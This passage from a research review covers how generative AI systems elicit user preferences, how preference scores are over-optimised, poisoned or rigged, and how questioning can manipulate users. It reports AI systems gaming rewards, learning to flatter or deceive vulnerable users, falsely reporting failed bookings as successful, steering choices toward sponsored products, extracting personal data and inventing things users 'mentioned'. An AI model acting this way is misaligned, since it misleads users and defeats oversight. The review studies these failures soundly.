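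Participants acted on 50% of the prompts that interrupted them and 37% of the less noticeable ones. They acted on 24% of prompts the first time they saw them, but only 13% to 15% when the prompts reappeared. Repetition may have put people off, but the prompts they skipped the first time were probably also the less interesting ones. Participants liked concrete alternatives best. Nine votes were for adding more of them and none were for removing them, whereas six of the 11 votes on a squiggle that only marked uncertainty were for removing it.

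Kim and colleagues report that attitudes to the prompts varied more between people than between tasks. Differences between participants explained 43% of the variation in how welcome the prompts were, and differences between tasks explained 4%. But with 36 sessions, grouping them by the 12 participants would explain about 31% of the variation by chance, and grouping them by the three tasks about 6%. The comparison is therefore weaker than it looks, and the differences were not statistically significant. Better evidence is that how much participants welcomed the prompts in their first two sessions predicted how much they welcomed them in the third (a correlation of 0.69).

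Three of the participants then used Ditto for at least six sessions each over several days. A profile based on a person's own history predicted later ratings better than pooled data did for two of the three, but it was little better at predicting which prompts people would act on. All three wanted a single profile of how they liked to be asked, which they could adjust for particular tasks.

These studies were small, and eight of the 12 participants in the main one had some training in design or interface development. Kim and colleagues did not compare Ditto with a version that asked nothing, so the ratings don't show that people would prefer an interface with questions to a good one without them.

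### Developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, favours asking in some situations but gives no exact threshold. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists a guideline to state assumptions and "ask clarifying questions when appropriate". Stating an assumption often requires less effort from users than asking them a question. For example, an assistant can deliver a watercolour and mention that it assumed this style, so only users who wanted something else need to reply.

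The October 2025 version by OpenAI (2025) connects asking questions to the risk of harmful actions. In its example, a user asks an assistant to clean up their desktop and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI instructs the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. A value-of-information calculation would lead to similar advice.

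Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models also says that waiting for a person during a long autonomous task can waste a lot of time. It encourages Claude to keep working where it can, for instance by making choices that are easy to reverse, and says that pausing is most worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

### How often deployed agents ask

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested language models on 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones and found that they recognised ambiguity but rarely asked about it.

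Anthropic's early 2026 usage data for Claude Code, its coding agent, suggest that agents ask questions more often when working on complex jobs. The Decoder reports that Claude Code paused to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex goals, according to the software company Cosmic, it asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%.

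Not all of these pauses were about unclear requests. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* gives Anthropic's breakdown of the most common reasons:

| Reason Claude paused | Share of pauses |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information | 21% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% |

Offering a choice between approaches can also reveal what the user wants, so up to about half of the pauses may have helped to establish intent. The figures don't show how many of the questions were necessary or how long Claude waited for replies. A low rate of interruption doesn't prove that users were satisfied, since some may have been away from the screen. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to provide technical context that Claude lacked. Claude might have obtained some of it by asking earlier.

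## How population preference scores are gamed and manipulated

No reward model scores every output correctly, and optimising a generator for high scores favours the outputs that are overrated, even if nobody intends this. People can also corrupt a population preference score deliberately, by adding false judgments to the training data or by exaggerating their own tastes when they rate outputs.

### Over-optimisation

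Over-optimisation means raising a score so far that it stops tracking the quality that developers built it to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in language models. Asking people to judge the outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its score as the true quality. They used this model to label comparisons, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and steered a generator with the smaller models' scores.

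The smaller models' scores kept rising, while true quality rose, levelled off and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the gain in true quality followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the steered generator and the original. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how fast the score's errors take over. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. Picking the best of 20 outputs then improves true quality by 0.92, and picking the best of about 150 improves it by 1.00, which is the peak. Picking the best of 22,000 improves it by only 0.75, although the winning output has a higher score than ever. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

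Random error in the score can explain why true quality rises more slowly than the score, but not why it falls. If the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any apparent gain is real, so quality keeps rising with the score. Quality falls only if the errors get worse among extreme outputs.

Developers can limit how far the generator drifts from the original, but they have to decide how far is safe. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the limit to the amount of training data. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence limit of $K$, they show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

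$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

They recommend raising $K$ in step with $\log M$, because a tighter limit wastes data and a looser one risks over-optimisation. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns, since going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 22%. It fitted their experiments on text closely, but the theory treats the quality of each possible output as independent of the others, so developers still have to find the right constant by experiment. Like Gao and colleagues, they treated a reward model's scores as the truth, so neither study shows when people would have started to dislike the results.

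### What happens to images

In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), an image generator's HPSv2 score kept rising during training, but its images became badly over-saturated at around step 160. One cause is that many training methods take the difference between each image's score and the group average, then divide it by the spread of the group's scores. Scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.301 and 0.302 therefore affect training as much as scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, even though the tiny differences may be noise. *Pref-GRPO* compares images in pairs instead, which preserved the original generator's style.

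In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a generator with several scores and found distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head in its images. They assembled 202 pairs in which one image had such flaws and the other did not. HPS scored the unflawed image higher in 108 pairs (53%), barely better than chance, and ImageReward did so in 133 (66%). Neither reward model detected the flaws consistently, even though pooled judgments should be most reliable for obvious defects.

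Over-optimisation also affects the details that users leave open. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that a generator began adding people to scenes when prompts did not mention any, and drifted towards anime when prompts did not ask for realism. Over-optimisation can even override explicit requests. After Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2, the model sometimes produced photorealistic images for prompts that asked for a storybook illustration.

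Three studies asked people to judge the results:

- In the six-person study by Maerten and colleagues, images optimised for HPSv3 would lose about 58% of comparisons with the unoptimised originals.
- In *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026), people compared 360 samples from DanceGRPO with samples from a method that had slightly lower reward scores. They preferred the lower-scoring method's image quality 69% of the time.
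- Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, tested generators trained to write legible text, which is a different goal from general appeal. The most heavily optimised one won on image quality in 8% of cases, compared with 33% for the original generator.

Preference training can also improve images. Ban and colleagues improved FLUX.2's performance in live votes by training it on a preference score combined with other checks. But when they trained a stronger generator, Ideogram-4, on the preference score and a check for legible text, an automated judge preferred the result to the original only 27% of the time. This may be because the score's errors outweigh its benefits when a generator is already good.

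### Biases that raters share

Some errors come from the raters themselves. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even when comparing two real photographs, they tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image. Telling them to judge fidelity instead of aesthetic preference reduced the bias but did not remove it.

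The researchers then used these choices to simulate a leaderboard. Attractive generated faces led less attractive real ones by 124 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. They also edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured the effect on five preference scores. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3, but not with ImageReward. Steering a model by such scores could override an explicit request for an unattractive face.

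*Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2025) found that HPSv3 scored deliberately unpolished photographs lower than clean generated images, even though the prompt asked for the unpolished style and the generated images lacked it. Adding raters would not correct a bias that most raters share. The 95% confidence filter behind HPSv3 might even strengthen the bias, since pairs on which everyone shares it pass easily.

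### The audit of sexualisation and stereotypes

In April 2026, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues examined what happens when a system optimises for such biases in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They left the generator unchanged and adjusted the random noise that each image starts from, over 100 steps, to raise its score. They did this with three fast generators, using PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, an aesthetic score and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. As a baseline, they also optimised a simple measure of fine detail that involves no human judgments or training data.

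The prompts used to study sexualisation described full-body photographs of men and women in ordinary situations, such as eating a pizza or holding a book, with no request for sexual content or more visible skin. A classifier checked the images for sexual content before and after optimisation. With PickScore, the share it flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Visible skin also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

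To study race, the researchers found starting noise that produced, for example, a Black doctor from the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They then optimised the score with the same prompt and classified the person in the new image by similarity to photographs of people who had reported their own race. The table shows how many images of people from each group changed to images of people classified as White:

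| Score optimised | Asian | Black | Latino | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93% | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| ImageReward | 84% | 81% | 64% | 76% |
| CLIP | 40% | 33% | 36% | 36% |
| PickScore | 31% | 8% | 24% | 21% |
| Aesthetic score | 16% | 6% | 39% | 20% |
| Fine detail (baseline) | 15% | 10% | 33% | 20% |

The baseline matters because optimisation can change a face for reasons unrelated to racial bias. PickScore and the aesthetic score were close to the baseline on average, while HPS and ImageReward were far above it. When HPS was optimised, 99% of images that began with a White person still showed a White person. Optimising ImageReward changed more than 39% of images of women into images classified as men.

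Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of images that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. Gender gaps were largest for prompts that named occupations, where faces of the gender that holds most of those jobs in the US scored higher. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest even when the prompt was negative, such as "dishonest". This suggests that the scores had learned a general preference for images of White people, as well as associations with particular words.

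This happens without an attacker. A small difference in score is enough, because the optimiser follows every change that raises the score, including a change of race unrelated to the request. The exact rates depend on the set-up. Automatic classifiers judged race, gender and sexual content, and each makes errors. The generators were fast, simplified models, and the researchers adjusted noise instead of retraining them. The population scores date from 2023, so the audit doesn't establish how HPSv3 or Arena's reward model would behave.

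### Defences against over-optimisation

One defence is a reward ensemble, which combines several scores so that an image has to do well on all of them. If three reward models give an image 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, a conservative system uses the lowest score, 0.2. This helps when the models make different mistakes. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with an object detector and got steadier training, but the images were still over-saturated and malformed because neither score reliably penalised those flaws. An ensemble of models trained on the same raters' choices would also favour attractive faces, as those raters did.

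Developers can add a check for a specific flaw. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to build a detector for malformed objects, and it picked out the well-formed image in 80% of their pairs. Adding the detector to HPS training raised an automatic realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic rating from 0.61 to 0.55.

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their trained generator and found two recurring tricks, garbled text and unwanted photorealism. They built detectors for both and used them as a veto. An image lost any credit from the preference score if a detector found a trick, but gained no extra credit for avoiding one. The veto version beat the original generator in 63% of automated comparisons, compared with 53% for a version that rewarded images for passing the detectors. But the veto version did no better overall than one with no detectors (64%),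 and the best result, 66%, came from averaging the two models' parameters. Detectors also catch only the tricks that someone has already noticed.

A better reward model can help too, as the human comparison in *HPSv3++* showed. But accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee that a score will stay reliable when a model is optimised for it. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compared its new reward model with HPSv3 under matched training, and over-optimisation appeared at a similar stage with both.

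Limiting how far a generator drifts from its original version is the most general defence, since it doesn't require knowing the score's errors in advance. Gao and colleagues found that a drift penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited drift but did not raise true quality at a given distance from the original, although they warned that this result might depend on their settings. A penalty can also preserve variety. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), adding one raised a diversity index from 36.9 to 43.7 for one generator trained on PickScore, while the reward fell from 0.59 to 0.55. No drift limit can remove a bias that the original generator already has, and a strict limit also blocks real improvements.

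### False votes and poisoned data

Suppose output A beats output B by 5,300 votes to 4,700 in 10,000 comparisons. If someone adds 601 false votes for B, B leads by 5,301 to 5,300. The result is reversed for everyone who uses the score, although only 5.7% of the votes are false. Altering existing votes takes fewer changes, because each one takes a vote from A and gives it to B, so 301 are enough.

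Collecting more votes raises the number of false votes needed to reverse a preference, but not their share relative to real votes. With five million real votes split 53 to 47 between A and B, an attacker would need 300,001 false votes. A larger majority is harder to reverse: an 80/20 split among 10,000 real votes would take 6,001. If the attacker narrowly reversed the majority, best-of-N selection would switch entirely from A to B, while gentle reinforcement learning would barely change the mix.

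Experiments on text models suggest that corrupting a small share of the comparisons can change a model's behaviour. *RLHFPoison* (2023) altered 5% of the comparisons in a safety dataset to try to make a chatbot's answers longer. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) added false comparisons, equal to 1% to 5% of the original data, that favoured mentioning a chosen person or company in a positive or negative light. Models trained with the resulting score made such mentions more often. The corrupted reward models were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary comparisons, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Both experiments are old, and the share needed may differ for an image score trained on millions of votes.

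Public leaderboards are open to manipulation because anyone can vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many votes it would take to change a language model's rank. Moving a model by one place took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving the lowest-ranked model in the test up four places took 381, while the same rise for the model in fifth place took 3,127. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks on 1.7 million past votes from Chatbot Arena, the text leaderboard that grew into Arena. Hundreds of new votes were enough to raise a model's rank, and the defences the researchers tested did not fully prevent the rigging.

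These numbers are small because neighbouring models have similar ratings. A thousand false votes would be 0.02% of the five million used to train Arena's image reward model, so a campaign to move a model up one place would probably have little effect on what the reward model favours overall. The effect could be larger if all the false votes concerned a subject that few honest voters had judged.

Rankings can also mislead when every vote is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues, reported that a few companies tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before choosing which to release. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each had a measurement error of about 10 rating points, the highest-scoring one would look about 20 points better than it was. Chatbot Arena's operators replied that private testing was open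 to all developers and that they published scores only for models that developers released. New votes after release would correct the measurement error, but Meta would still benefit from having had 27 chances to find a version that suits the voters.

Rater checks, such as the qualifying test for HPSv3's annotators, catch some false votes. Ban and colleagues also removed careless voters before training. Collecting several judgments for each pair limits any one person's influence. But someone who wants to corrupt a score can answer the test questions honestly and lie later. Many accounts that each cast a few plausible votes are also hard to distinguish from real people with unusual tastes.

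### Raters who exaggerate

Even a legitimate rater has a reason to misreport. Suppose five raters want images with brightness levels of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and a system uses the average, 5.4. The rater who wants 9 can raise the average to 9 by claiming to want 27. In pairwise comparisons, that rater can exaggerate by picking the brighter image every time, even when it is too bright, because the Bradley-Terry model treats consistent choices as evidence of strong preference.

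A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single rater can, in the worst case, make the outcome almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the rater, really cares about.

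If a method is strategyproof, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences, it can deliver as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable average utility with $k$ raters, so ten raters might get a tenth of what was possible. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. Following one rater fails when everyone else disagrees with that person, and a fixed pair fails when nobody likes either option. More data doesn't help, because the loss comes from the rule and not from uncertainty about what people want.

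This is a worst case over all possible preferences. With further assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues get a much better result by using medians. In the brightness example, the median stays at 5 whether the last rater claims to want 9 or 27. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and then chooses the output that does best under cautious estimates. A small incentive to lie remains because the estimates are uncertain, but the bound on it halves when each rater supplies four times as many comparisons.

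The method needs many comparisons from each identifiable rater, but a public voting site may get only a few from each visitor. It also assumes that a score is a weighted sum of known features and that the generator can vary those features independently, which is doubtful for images. Fake accounts can still move a median. For example, two extra raters who claim to want a brightness of 10 would raise the median from 5 to 6.

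Medians also ignore strong preferences held by a minority. If most raters of the college-admissions chatbot give no weight to mentioning the Pell Grant, the median weight is zero, however much the other raters value it. Using the median stops raters from gaining influence by exaggerating, but it also stops raters with unusually strong, honest preferences from having more influence.

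## How interactive elicitation can manipulate or be manipulated

False votes can corrupt a pooled score for everyone, but they have much less influence on a system that asks each user what they want. Such a system depends on the user's answers, which can change with the way it asks. Outsiders can also exploit questions the system hasn't asked.

### When a question creates its answer

Suppose a user requests a portrait, and the system asks whether the background should be a brick wall or a bookshelf. The user, who has never thought about it, picks the bookshelf and wants one from then on. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, because the person forms it while answering.

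Irrelevant details can affect such answers. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. This shift towards an arbitrary number is called anchoring. A 2012 replication by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found much weaker effects, so the original effect may be unusually large.

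Defaults also affect people's answers. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. When the form assumed they were not donors, 42% chose to become one, compared with 82% who stayed donors when it assumed they were and 79% who chose to donate when there was no default. Only the version with no default made it possible to tell that the non-donor default distorted the answers more.

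The order of options can have a similar effect on a system's estimates. In the earlier example, 30% of users want a rusty robot, and one click on a rusty robot raises the probability that this user wants one to 76%. Now suppose that 40% of clicks go to whichever picture comes first. If the rusty robot came first, a click on it raises the probability only to 46%, so a sleek robot is still the better guess. If the rusty robot came second, a click on it still raises the probability to 76%. A system that ignores order will therefore overestimate how likely users are to want whatever it shows first.

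### Telling discovery from pressure

A preference can be constructed without being manipulated. Participants in the APE and Ditto studies said that questions gave them ideas, and many were glad of it. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Showing four pictures in a particular order fits neither description well, because it involves no reasons and no false statements. The important question is then whether the user would object to the influence if they knew about it.

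Nobody can observe this directly, but some tests help. One is to show the options in a different order to different users. Suppose 36% of users firmly want option A, 24% firmly want option B, and the other 40% pick whatever comes first. Then 76% choose A when it comes first and 36% choose it when it comes second. The difference is the share of users whose answer depended on the order:

$$f = P(A \mid A \text{ first}) - P(A \mid A \text{ second})$$

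This assumes that nobody favours the last option. The test also misses any influence that is the same in both orders, such as a more flattering description of A.

Another test is to ask again later. If a user picks neon lighting today and rejects it next week, the first answer probably depended partly on the circumstances in which it was given, though people can also simply change their minds. A stable answer is harder to interpret, because influence can last. In an experiment from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later.

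A more direct test is to tell users how the system tried to influence them, then let them choose again. Researchers have tried this with purchases.

### Steering people towards sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so readers choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time.

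| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade readers and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

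The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero. Labels and a warning helped readers spot the promotion but did not significantly reduce its effect.

The chatbots often steered readers toward sponsored books by making the alternatives look worse. They wrote 67 more words about sponsored books than about the others, and added caveats to the others. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not control which tactics the chatbots used. A system that asks questions could steer users the same way by describing one answer warmly and the others in a couple of words.

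After choosing, readers could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, a drop that could be due to chance.

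Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction, but a reader can be content with a sponsored book and still have preferred another. The chatbot retrieved five books that matched each request, and one was randomly chosen as the sponsored book, so it was often about as suitable as the rest. The experiment shows that a chatbot can easily sway a choice between similar options, but not that readers would accept a book they had reason to dislike.

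### Gradual influence on political views

A chatbot that questions someone every day might influence them slowly without their noticing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this kind of covert influence on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

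Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the effect in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* did, 8 or 9 points would remain after a month, still far more than the covert chatbot's effect.

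Open persuasion can change behaviour as well as opinions. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot cannot force anyone to talk to it, so survey experiments that assign people to these conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy.

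That reassurance applies less well to a system that asks questions. An economic policy may seldom come up in ordinary use, so people in the covert group may have seen few arguments about it. A system that asks questions can raise a topic itself. It can ask about a portrait's background when the user is about to decide, and it also writes the possible answers.

People also often have political views already, and they hear about politics from many other sources. A reader choosing between five unfamiliar novels has less to go on, and a user asking for an image may have no view at all about a bookshelf in it. Choices about images are therefore probably closer to the book experiment, where even the chatbot that hid its aim raised the share of sponsored choices by 14 percentage points over neutral descriptions. But the harm is usually smaller, and a user who dislikes the finished image can see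 the problem immediately.

### Why rewarding approval encourages flattery

An assistant can learn to manipulate its users even if nobody instructs it to. This can happen when developers train it to maximise approval and flattery or deception earns better ratings than honest help.

Suppose 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and of flattery 20% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 20% of the time and of flattery 90% of the time. An assistant could follow any of these policies:

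| Policy | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Flatters everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Flatters only the 2% | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Training for approval favours the last policy if the assistant can recognise the 2% of users who are vulnerable. Average approval rises by only 1.4 points, which would look like a small improvement to a developer. If a reviewer read 50 random conversations, there would be a 36% chance that none of them involved a vulnerable user.

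Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training a model on user feedback can lead it to manipulate users, at least simulated ones. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to behave safely. Language models played the users and gave feedback equivalent to a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant to produce more of what earned approval, collected new conversations and repeated the process. They used about 128,000 opening prompts across four settings.

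In therapy-like conversations, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour when users wanted approval for it. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks. In political conversations, it agreed with extreme opinions.

The fourth setting was booking travel, where the assistant's booking tool always failed and users could not see the error. Users disliked hearing about failures, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, or kept requesting more details. Both would look like ordinary clarifying questions in a transcript, but the first discouraged the user from booking and the second concealed the failure.

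In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did. These users' background descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It also learned to target them when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

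Standard precautions worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another language model flagged as harmful helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the assistant stopped lying about success but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained assistant scored the same as the original on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

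These results are two years old and come from small models of at most 27 billion parameters. The researchers also designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable and describe their advice setting as unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can produce when some users approve of harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is in commercial assistants.

### The GPT-4o rollback

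A few months later, a related problem affected real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

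Users give a thumbs-up to rate their own conversations, but OpenAI used everyone's ratings to train a single model. In training, the ratings therefore worked much like a population preference score, and users who never rewarded flattery got the same flattering model as everyone else.

OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on users' approval. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive results. A trial that measures approval is unlikely to reveal that a model has learned to win approval through sycophancy.

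OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the explanation doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when trial results were good. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That weighting would help when users later regret following bad advice, but not when they never learn that a better option existed.

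### Simulated users who play along

A model that asks questions can also learn bad habits because its simulated users don't object to them. One model trained by Bose and colleagues began its questions with "You mentioned", followed by something the user had never said. In one published example, a violin maker wants a medical explanation that groups symptoms into recognisable patterns and lets him go at his own pace. The assistant told him that he had mentioned a preference for "auditory repetition", and later that he had mentioned knowing about the complications of blood transfusions.

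The simulated violin maker never corrected these claims. In four of his five replies he said he had no strong preference or wasn't sure, and the assistant never asked about either of the things he wanted. Bose and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model exploited a flaw in its training reward. But the example doesn't show that the false claims earned a higher reward. They may have persisted because nothing in training discouraged them.

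A real user who half remembers an earlier conversation might accept the claim, and the assistant would then record an invented preference as confirmed, which could be worse than wasting a question. Developers could reduce the risk by having simulated users contradict false statements. Pranav M R and colleagues took a step in this direction by telling their simulated user not to give answers that the full image description didn't support.

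### Questions that draw out private information

Some questions benefit the system's operator more than the user. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of 12 chatbots. Some were ordinary assistants, and the others were designed to collect personal information by asking for it directly, by giving useful help first, or by responding with empathy and reassurance.

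The chatbots designed to collect information obtained significantly more of it than the ordinary ones. The empathetic chatbots were the most effective, although the researchers had expected the ones that gave help first to collect the most. Their users saw little more privacy risk than users of the ordinary chatbots. Chatbots based on a larger model also seemed to obtain more information without making people much more suspicious.

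*Dialoging Resonance* (2021), an earlier study of film recommendations and conversations about COVID-19, found that people revealed more about themselves when a chatbot revealed more about itself. A friendly tone makes questions more pleasant to answer, but it may make people less careful about what they disclose.

Value of information is a partial test of a question, because an assistant has no good reason to ask something if the answer couldn't change the output. To make a birthday card, for example, it needs the child's name but not the child's school. A determined operator could still get around this test by offering to put the school's crest on the card, which would make the school relevant to the output.

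### Shopping agents and explicit preferences

An agent that asks too little can be manipulated in a different way. When a user sends it to buy something without stating any preferences, the seller's page can influence the choices the user left open.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had agents compare two similar products and put one in a shopping basket. In some trials, the researchers added a line below one product's name, such as "This product is a best seller!" These lines are nudges, which steer a choice without removing any options. The experiment covered 17 models and more than 80,000 trials, and 30 people made the same kinds of choices for comparison.

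A nudge made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. In the same test, the effect was 37.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 13.4 for GPT-5, while a few models barely responded. When the two products had the same price and rating, the effect grew to 55.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53.3 for GPT-5. Some of the nudges, such as a two-for-one offer, were good reasons to choose a product, so responding to them was not always a mistake. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) also found that models were much more susceptible than people to defaults, suggestions and highlighted information.

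Stating the user's preferences greatly changed the results. When six of the models were told that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, a line about expert approval lost nearly all its effect on them. So an assistant that asks about such preferences beforehand could protect its user from a seller's tricks.

In the same experiment, when the profile said that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents chose the recommended product almost every time and mostly ignored price and ratings. When it said that the user was on a tight budget, price dominated their choices. The agents treated each preference as a rule, so a user's careless answer could affect every later purchase. If a leading question had produced the statement about experts, any seller who wrote "recommended by experts" could exploit it.

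### Safeguards for questioning

The simplest safeguard is to present options neutrally. A system can describe them at similar length, avoid preselecting one and randomise their order. The order can still influence an individual user, but randomising it prevents the system from always favouring the same option. The system can also offer "no preference" and a space for another answer, although APE's users rarely chose "Other". The book experiment suggests that a "Sponsored" label is a poor substitute for even-handed descriptions.

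An editable record of inferred wishes would let users correct mistakes. Each entry should show whether it came from the user's words, a click or a guess, so that users could check a false "You mentioned" against what they actually said. Hahn and colleagues' prototype has an editable belief graph, but they tested how well it improved images, not whether it prevented manipulation. Users may also approve a record without reading it closely. In the study of smart locks and group dinners, people were more likely to miss errors in the parts of a response that the assistant had asked about.

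Letting users skip questions protects their privacy and avoids forcing them to invent a preference. This works only if skipping has no hidden consequences. If a shopping assistant treats every skipped question as permission to choose the sponsored product, the user loses control by declining to answer. Letting users skip also conflicts with making questions easier, because when A-MPQC follows a refusal with a simpler question, it puts pressure on someone who didn't want to answer.

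Salvi and colleagues call for separating recommendations from commercial goals and for independent audits of chatbots' instructions and behaviour. Their results support the separation, because most of the effect came from giving the chatbot a sales goal rather than from listing sponsored books first, and a company can decide not to set such a goal.

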